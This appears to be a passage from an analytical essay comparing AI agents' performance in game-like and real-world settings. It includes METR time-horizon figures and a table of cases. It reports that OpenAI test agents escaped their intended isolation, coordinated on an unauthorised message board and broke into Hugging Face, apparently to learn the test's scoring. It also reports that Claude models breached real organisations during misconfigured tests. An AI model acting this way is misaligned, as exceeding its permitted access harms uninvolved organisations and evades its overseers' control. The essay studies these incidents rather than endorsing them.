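In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

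Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In all these cases, the opponent was a working organisation with ordinary security, and its staff did not know that a test was under way. Nobody had given a team of human hackers the same task, so there is no human baseline.

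The Hugging Face break-in has some features of strategy. The agents pursued their goal by a route that the test's designers had not offered, which a chess program cannot do because it chooses only among legal moves. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring worked. If so, the agents attacked one target because it might help them with another. They also shared what they learned along the way.

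Technical skill applied over many attempts could explain much of the same result. An attempt to break into a computer system usually succeeds or fails quickly, and the attacker loses little by failing. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, even if none had a good plan. The agents were not really independent, but the example shows why little can be inferred about any one agent's judgement from the success of such a large group. Coordination was also easier than in Diplomacy, because agents working on the same test have little reason to betray each other.

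The agents also gained no lasting advantage over people who had been alerted. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source and begun to contain them. The incident shows that agents can do serious damage before anyone responds, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would fare in a long conflict with an opponent who was expecting them.

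Agents' progress is also easiest to measure in software. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

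Most of METR's tasks involve software, with fixed scoring and no opponent. Such a task can stay the same for the 16 hours a person works on it, but during a negotiation of that length the other side may find a new ally or change its demands. A time horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model could negotiate for 16 hours as well as a skilled person.

### How far each case is from a game

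Some of these cases have fewer features of a bounded game than others, and the cases with the fewest don't have the toughest opponents.

| Case | Missing features of a game | Opponent | Were people trying to win? | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization V and VI | None, though practice in VI is slow and costly | Built-in players and, in V, other models | No people took part | None |
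| Vending-Bench | Complete rules | Simulated suppliers, and rival models in one version | No people took part | One person's attempt at the original version |
| Magentic Marketplace | Complete rules | Models selling for restaurants | No people took part | None |
| Project Vend | Complete rules and simulation | Customers | Some were, by trickery | None |
| Persuasion experiments | Complete rules and simulation | Human persuaders in separate conversations | Yes, mostly for cash prizes | Members of the public, canvassers and champion debaters |
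| Hugging Face break-in | Complete rules and a simulation of the defenders | A company's ordinary security | Staff protected the company but did not know about the test | None |
| Project Deal | Complete rules, simulation and a fully stated objective | Other Claude agents | No, people could not step in | None |

Only the persuasion experiments set AI against highly skilled people who had prepared and had money at stake, and each of those conversations lasted only minutes. Project Vend lasted months, and its AI shopkeeper faced people who kept inventing new tricks, but nobody knows how much a human shopkeeper would have earned from the same customers.
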